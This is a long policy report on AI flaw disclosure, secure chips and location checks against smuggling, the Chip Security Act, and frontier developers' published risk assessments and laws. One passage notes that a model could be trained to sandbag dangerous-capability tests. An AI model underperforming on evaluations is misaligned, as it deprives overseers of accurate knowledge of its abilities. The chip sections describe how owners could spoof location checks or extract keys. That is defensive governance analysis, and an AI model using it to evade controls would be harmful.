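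With FLARE-AI, the researcher answers no, yes and no to the opening questions, fills in the six required fields and names the three assistants. FLARE-AI suggests the three developers and other suitable recipients, such as CERT, and sends the same report to those the researcher selects.

Each company still has to reproduce the flaw and repair its own product. The researcher also has to agree on a publication date with all three, because if OpenAI finished first and published the details, Google's and Anthropic's users would still be exposed. FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a flaw to every company, but it can't shorten the wait for the slowest one to fix it.

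Several developers and coordinators helped with the design and committed to receiving reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether people report more flaws or companies fix them sooner. Their evidence so far comes from the consultations, in which some security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe.

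### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

All these programmes are voluntary, but the EU has made parts of the procedure compulsory for software. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure and to notify the authorities when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

A researcher's private report doesn't trigger the duty to notify if nobody has exploited the vulnerability yet. Biased rankings and false answers would normally fall outside the duty too, because they are not vulnerabilities in the usual sense. FLARE-AI doesn't fill this gap, because it is not meant to produce the reports that regulators require. Laws on frontier AI have separate rules for reporting serious incidents.

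### Publication, secrecy and the speed of repairs

Publishing a flaw early lets users protect themselves and other developers check their own models, and it gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. But secrecy is easier to justify for AI models than for most software, because a jailbreak may still work after 90 days, perhaps on several companies' models. Publishing the exact prompt could then help attackers for a long time.

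Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty agree not to disclose their findings without the company's permission, even if Anthropic has already fixed the flaw. This secrecy is understandable for methods of extracting information about biological weapons, but a competitor whose model has the same weakness may never hear of it, and outsiders can't judge whether the fix works. A researcher could instead send the details privately to all affected developers and publish only a general description. This would avoid giving attackers a working prompt, though it would put less pressure on the companies than full publication would.

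The best evidence on repair speed comes from ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerability reports to companies and gives them 120 days to respond. Among the vulnerabilities that companies fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data covered only six weeks and 28 cases.

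The yearly medians are all just below the deadline. Companies may be timing their work to meet it, and if so, a shorter deadline might produce faster repairs. Or the repairs may just take that long. Faster repair does seem possible, at least for a company with plenty of staff, such as Google. The median for outside reports about its Chrome browser fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026, and reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days.

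Zhang and colleagues also found that the time between disclosure and attack had not noticeably shortened. This somewhat eases the fear that AI tools now let attackers exploit a published flaw almost at once.

None of these figures measures how quickly companies repair flaws in AI models. AI developers seldom publish the reports they receive, so outsiders can't calculate a median repair time. If developers published only the dates when they received each report and changed the model, researchers could start to work out whether 90 days is a sensible deadline for AI flaws, without anyone having to reveal a working attack.

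## Secure hardware for AI, 2018 to 2026

A company can fix most software with an update, but it can't rewire a chip it has already sold. This makes mistakes in a chip expensive, and it makes security features built into the circuits hard for a buyer to remove. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI chips could prevent copying, restrict access and make it easier to audit how people used them. By 2026, AI chips on sale could prove which software they were running and hide data from the data centre's operators. The US Congress was close to requiring a way to check whether exported chips had ended up in China.

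### Keys, start-up software, memory and attestation

Suppose a hospital rents an AI chip in a cloud company's data centre to analyse patient records, and doesn't want the cloud company's staff to read them. Four features of the chip can help:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own secret key, a long number that should never leave the chip. The hospital sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the hospital checks the signature against a public record from the manufacturer. This proves to the hospital that it is dealing with a genuine chip. The random number rules out a recording of an old reply.
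2. When the chip starts up, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its basic software and refuses to run an altered version. This protects the chip's owner and users from tampering, but it proves nothing to the hospital, which can't watch the check. Signed software can also have bugs.
3. Protected memory encrypts the records or blocks other programs from reading them, including those of the cloud company's administrators. The hospital still can't tell from a distance whether the protection is on.
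4. Attestation solves that problem. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software and settings and signs it. If the fingerprint matches the one the hospital expects, the hospital sends the records. It now has proof of which software is running, though not that the software is harmless.

Mobile phones use a simpler version of the idea. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the example of the unique number that every phone sends to its network. The network can use this number to refuse a phone that someone has reported stolen.

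Chip makers sell this combination as "confidential computing". It arrived in stages on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work. In April 2025 it did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, which includes most work with large models, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) attributes the progress to demand for better security for models and data.

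### Controls on the chip's owner

In the hospital's case, the chip protects a customer. Regulators could use the same features to check or limit what the chip's owner does. Researchers have proposed four main controls:

- A location check shows roughly where a chip is, so that officials can look for smuggled ones.
- An expiring licence is a signed permission without which the chip stops or slows down. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't set back, or a counter that allows a fixed amount of computation per licence.
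- A usage record is a signed count of the chip's computation. It would give auditors reliable figures for the accounting of computing power that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020.
- A limit on linking lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a few fixed partners. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a small group of chips could run a model but would be far too slow to train a frontier one.

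Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that AI chips already had much of what such controls need, but that manufacturers would have to strengthen it against determined attackers. They sorted attackers into three classes. The first, such as large American companies, would spend little on cheating and be very afraid of discovery. The second, such as shell companies, would spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. The third, such as rogue states, might spend a great deal and not care about being discovered. A control that is good enough against the first class may be useless against the third.

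Kulp and colleagues at RAND worked out two of the controls, "offline licensing" and "fixed set", in a paper on "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". They hoped that chips with such features could be exempt from some export controls. US officials later considered a similar exemption. In March 2026 they were drafting a rule under which even exports of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a government licence, unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented buyers from linking them, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relied on a Reuters report.

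### How a location check works

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took.

Suppose the signed reply arrives after 1 millisecond. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum, so the signal covered at most 300 km there and back, and the chip is at most 150 km away. Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of about 100 km. In general:

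- greatest distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds (vacuum)
- greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds (fibre)

The chip also needs time to sign. If signing took half of the millisecond, the true limits would be 75 km and 50 km, but the landmark has to calculate the limits as if signing took no time.

The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer than the speed of light allows. For example, Guangzhou is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Guangzhou would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. Placing another computer in Singapore to forward the messages wouldn't help, because the random number would still have to travel to Guangzhou and the signature back. That computer could answer sooner only if the owner had copied the chip's key to it.

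No signal can beat the vacuum limit, but using it turns each millisecond of ordinary delay into more distance than the fibre limit does, so more honest owners fail to show that their chips are where they should be. After experiments with real connections, IAPS thought these failures might happen more than half the time. The fibre limit is easier for honest owners to meet, but someone with a fast radio link could make a chip seem up to a third closer than it is.

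Internet traffic also takes detours. A message between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds there and back, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds only shows that two places are within 35,600 km of each other, which is true of any two places on Earth. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips and well connected. IAPS thought several landmarks would probably be enough for Africa or South America, but places near China or Russia would need one for each major city or small region. Even then, a reply may not show which side of a border a chip is on. Kaliningrad in Russia is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a 1-millisecond reply to a landmark in Gdansk could come from either city.

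Showing that a chip is outside China is easier than finding its exact location. An owner can't pass the check for being outside China by delaying the chip's replies, because a chip that replies slowly fails. But when the check estimates an exact location, the owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites research in which attackers shifted the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

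A failed check helps investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since the chip may be broken, in storage or on a bad connection. IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

In 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed checks with inventory management software, other ways of locating chips, such as satellite navigation, and inspections in person, by post or by video. They concluded that only timed checks and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026). Satellite navigation is more precise, but IAPS notes that attackers can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and reception inside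 data centres is poor.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. Feldgoise still said timed checks had serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

### When the owner can open the machine

All four controls depend on the chip keeping its key secret from its owner. In 2025 and 2026 security researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protected memory of widely used processors. In some cases they could also obtain the attestation keys, which would let them sign false statements that look genuine. Chip makers generally don't promise that protected memory will withstand physical attacks.

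The hospital can manage this problem by choosing a cloud company with guards and locked server rooms. A smuggler, however, has the chip in his own building and plenty of time to attack it. These attacks don't automatically defeat location checks, since a manufacturer could keep the location key in a better protected part of the chip. But someone would have to test that part against an owner willing to take the machine apart.

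In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed a stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in work for the British research funding agency ARIA. Each AI chip, or a small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which could read everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased its keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

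If a developer promised not to use more than a certain amount of computation to train a model, the guarantee processors would count the work done on each chip and exchange signed totals. They could then produce a signed statement that the training had stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. In a stricter version, they would stop the chips at the limit. Either the chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules, which is why FlexHEG also appears in proposals for checking compliance with treaties. To keep the rules current, each guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or block its chip, so an update would also work like an expiring licence.

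The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a major state's intelligence service, which is far more than current products attempt. The design would also have to be open for everyone to inspect, and all sides would have to trust the factories. Some promises would remain hard to check even with perfect hardware. For example, a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues called making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem. They were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible but expected early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

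Manufacturers could work towards the design gradually. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) cover changes to software and firmware as well as new hardware, which could be built into the chip or added later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licences and fixed sets in parallel.

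The controls had reached very different stages by December 2026:

| Function | Stage | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip keys, signed start-up software and attestation | In products | Whether keys stay secret from an owner with physical access |
| Protected memory | In products | The same |
| Location reports through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | In products | Whether a dishonest owner could fool it |
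| Timed location checks | Prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips | How well they work across the world's networks |
| Expiring licences as an export control | Design | Who issues them, and whether buyers accept that |
| Signed usage records for outside auditors | Design | How to count different kinds of work |
| Limits on linking to a fixed set of chips | Design | Whether owners can find a way around them |
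| FlexHEG | Design | Whether the enclosure can resist a state |

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The chips are hard to track because they may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

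Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The non-profit C4ADS traced much smaller amounts in trade records, such as $13.4 million of chips that travelled through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). These figures can all be right, because investigators count only the chips they find. The total would be twice their count if they missed half of all smuggled chips, and ten times their count if they missed 90%.

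Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that May with the Republican Bill Huizenga, focuses on tracking. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the audits need not be random. If owners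 know when the auditors are coming, they can move the evidence first.

In July 2026 senators planned to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the final version. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported this the next day and added that Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

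Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. The CSET team had concluded that inventory software was not secure enough, so if the Commerce Department accepts it, companies could comply with the law by using a method that smugglers can defeat.

### Nvidia and Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's own representatives had privately told him something like "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes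 Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The prototypes show that the method can work, but the trade group's doubts were partly about using it on a global scale.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program that lets customers monitor their chips in different data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the program could show which country a chip was in but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In October 2026, Nvidia still described the known diversion of chips as insignificant.

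Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November after reports about his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the US for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it follows the export rules, and Huang has said there is no evidence of diversion.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit the location and identity of their chips. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than a quarter of the number in the smuggling estimate, and the chips most likely to disappear may belong to buyers that aren't cloud companies.

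### Hidden access, privacy and lost sales

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and the systems that use them. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that attaching the Act to the defence bill has hindered debate.

The risk depends on what manufacturers build. For a timed check, a chip only has to sign a random number, without revealing a customer's data or obeying outside commands, although any added code can have bugs. Licences are more dangerous, because someone who blocked their renewal could shut down many data centres at once. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the Act as introduced did not require a "kill switch" and ruled out features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process.

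In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China has also discouraged companies from buying American AI chips in order to support its own manufacturers, though it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Its objections to tracking therefore also serve a commercial purpose, but buyers in other countries may share the worry about hidden access.

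Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, fears that tracking would broadcast the locations of sensitive sites. This objection is weaker for timed checks, which locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. A central register of exact addresses would attract spies more than the timing data would, but IAPS recommends combining a register with timed checks because the register makes false locations much harder to maintain.

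Hoefer also points out that a customer with ties to China may be using a chip in Singapore, which would pass every location check. Other rules have to cover remote use, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step toward blocking Chinese firms' access to clusters of chips that could train advanced models.

Critics of the Act say honest companies would bear most of the compliance costs while smugglers evaded the tracking requirement. The CAIS Action Fund replies that tracking could increase exports, because without it officials must choose between broad restrictions, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which allow more smuggling. Both effects on sales are plausible, but nobody can compare them until foreign customers have had to decide whether to buy chips under the new requirement.

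If the Act becomes law, officials will be able to find out that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but they won't be able to switch it off. Foster plans to propose that power in 2027, in a bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Foreign buyers would then depend on the US government to keep their data centres running, which would give them more reason to look for another supplier.

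## Published risk assessments, from promises to law, 2023 to 2026

A location check can show officials where a chip is, but not what a model trained on it could help someone do. For that, officials mostly depend on the developer, which runs most of the tests and decides how much to publish. Companies first promised governments in 2023 that they would publish this kind of information. By 2026 the EU and California required them to publish some of it, and a similar New York law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

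### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. One was to publish "transparency reports" on what their systems could do, where they fell short, and which uses were appropriate or inappropriate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The reports would also cover safety tests and risks to society. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

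The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A company whose new model only equalled GPT-4 could therefore argue that the text did not cover that model. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best model.

Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

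In May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government, they promised to be open about their approach to safety and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. A safety framework explains how a company will measure severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not yet published a framework would do so before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The companies could leave out information if publishing it would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

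There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let government testers try their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### How researchers scored the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Seven indicators covered publication, including whether a company reported its model's limitations. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

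The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company had reported its model's capabilities, which also helps market the model. OpenAI did not get the points for reporting limitations or appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming on every kind of risk named in the commitments.

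Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Companies did best on watermarking, at 92%, partly because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if its website said nothing about it, even though the company had never promised to publish its security measures. The result reflects worse on the White House commitments than on any one company, because nobody had set up a way to check whether the signatories were keeping them.

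The Seoul promise was easier to check, since a framework either exists or doesn't. In 2025 the research organisation METR found 12 published frameworks, while 20 companies had signed by then. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices, and the highest grade in its December 2025 index was a C+.

### How companies rewrote their policies

A company that writes its own safety framework can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

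In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also places less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

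Anthropic now publishes a system card with each new model and, at intervals, a Risk Report covering all its models. Each later system card explains whether the new model changes the report's assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July, so readers also need the system cards for models released since then.

There is a reasonable case for the change in method, because tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, and a company that must answer yes or no will make them look more certain than they are. Weakening the promise to pause is a separate decision that this argument does not support. The argument for it is that if one careful company stops, less careful competitors take the lead. The Seoul commitments were meant to address this problem by getting many companies to make the same promise,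 but they provided no remedy if one withdrew.

### How a developer builds an assessment

Most frontier developers build their assessments in roughly the same way. For biological weapons, the steps are:

1. Describe a threat scenario, including who the attacker is and what currently stops them. One scenario might be a person with a science degree who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical knowledge.
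2. Choose capability tests that stand in for the missing knowledge. Developers often run these on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do.
3. Compare the results with a threshold, which is a level of ability the company has described in advance and tied to additional safeguards.
4. Add the safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), and try to get past them.
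5. Judge how much risk remains.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose 10 groups a year try to make such a weapon, and the chance of success is 1% for each group without the model and 3% with it. The model would then cause 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 additional successes a year. If the safeguards keep 90% of the groups from getting useful help, that falls to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

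The capability tests help estimate only the difference between 1% and 3%, and the attacks on the safeguards help estimate only the 90%. A laboratory test can't establish how many groups will try. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, so developers describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible".

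A company can also add safeguards before it is sure it needs them. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of the company's older thresholds, according to *System card*, a summary of the model's tests.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk:

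- A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model at CB-2 can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The main reason given for the second finding is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The case for Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the older model's results, which Anthropic described at length in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (These two are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards.)

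The main measurements for Mythos 5.1 were:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Design of DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | Even the "low concern" level requires all 10 |
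| Prediction and design of RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of the human participants | 57 people with relevant skills |
| Biology experts' rating of how much the model helped them | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert |

For CB-1, the first two results are evidence that the model knows a lot, and the third suggests that it cannot reliably do one of the harder steps. None of them shows whether a beginner could make anything in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model has reached this threshold, so it treats the model as having reached it as a precaution. It also plans to drop the DNA test, because a good score may not mean that the designs would work.

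Small differences between models' scores mean little here. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order.

The decision on CB-2 depends much more on judgement. On the RNA task one of the model's eight attempts beat the best human at prediction, so the automated tests alone would not show that it is far from expert level. Anthropic relied instead on what people noticed while working with it. They found that:

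- the model rarely had new ideas, and kept proposing the same design however they prompted it;
- it accepted a user's plan instead of questioning it, and played down obstacles until someone challenged it;
- it occasionally misrepresented the findings of real papers;
- it gave guesses as firm numbers and proposed laboratory work that ignored the limits on space and staff.

An expert would catch many of these errors, but someone who needed the model in place of an expert might not, which is a good reason to think the model falls short of CB-2. However, the evidence consists of impressions from a few people, who did not all agree. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4.

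An exercise run by Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. The firm paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

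This result suggests that a team may need less specialist knowledge than before, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2. Everyone in the exercise had a partner skilled at using the model, all the biologists had doctorates, and nobody had to carry out the plan. Specialists also noticed a drawback that the model had missed.

An earlier version of the CB-2 threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold now concerns replacing world-leading specialists, a change Anthropic describes as a clarification. The biology experts' median rating of 2 means the model gave specific information and saved them meaningful time. That clearly falls short of replacing a world-leading specialist, but under the older wording Anthropic would have had to explain why it did not count as help for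 a team with experts.

An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. It says that fewer than ten experts probably took part in the human tests. It also argues that the RNA task may have understated the model's ability. The model could use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure a model's work), worth $50, while people had two to three hours, at $150 to $250 an hour. A larger budget might have raised the model's score, and Anthropic could settle this by publishing results for several budgets.

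Their strongest objection is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its conclusion on chemical and biological risk. Frontier Design Group ran an exercise, but Anthropic interpreted all the results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the model's outside evaluators. But METR (2026) studied only whether the model would speed up AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved it.

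The safeguards partly make up for the uncertainty, because they would still restrict ordinary users if Anthropic is wrong about CB-2. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5, like Fable 5.1, the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5. These also restrict some legitimate research, but biologists can apply for an exemption through a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

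"The same safeguards" is vague, though. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic had reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. To judge the remaining risk, a reader would need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

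The following month Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and CB-2 concerns replacing the rarest experts. Many scientists fall between these groups, and a model that only saves them time could still matter.

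### Laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice that helps them show compliance appeared in July 2025. Most large developers signed it, though xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law more closely.

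| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above similar limits for computation and revenue |
| What they assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks they identify | Catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same as in California |
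| What the regulator receives | The safety framework and a report on each model | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports, and a statement identifying the developer and its owners |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
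| Permitted redactions | In public summaries, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar grounds |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
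| Start of enforcement | The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | The attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026 | January 2027 |

California relies more than the EU on publishing companies' risk reports. Journalists and rival companies can use these reports to spot broken promises, but nobody outside the reporting company routinely sees the evidence behind them. In the EU, the AI Office gets a fuller account than the public does, including the supporting evidence, so citizens have to trust the office to read the reports carefully.

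The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. A single $1 million fine in California would be 0.002% of turnover, so the threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably matters more there.

In California, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company still chooses its own thresholds and can revise them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A careful company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Anthropic says it keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and the EU's Code, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Rewriting the voluntary policy does not by itself break the law.

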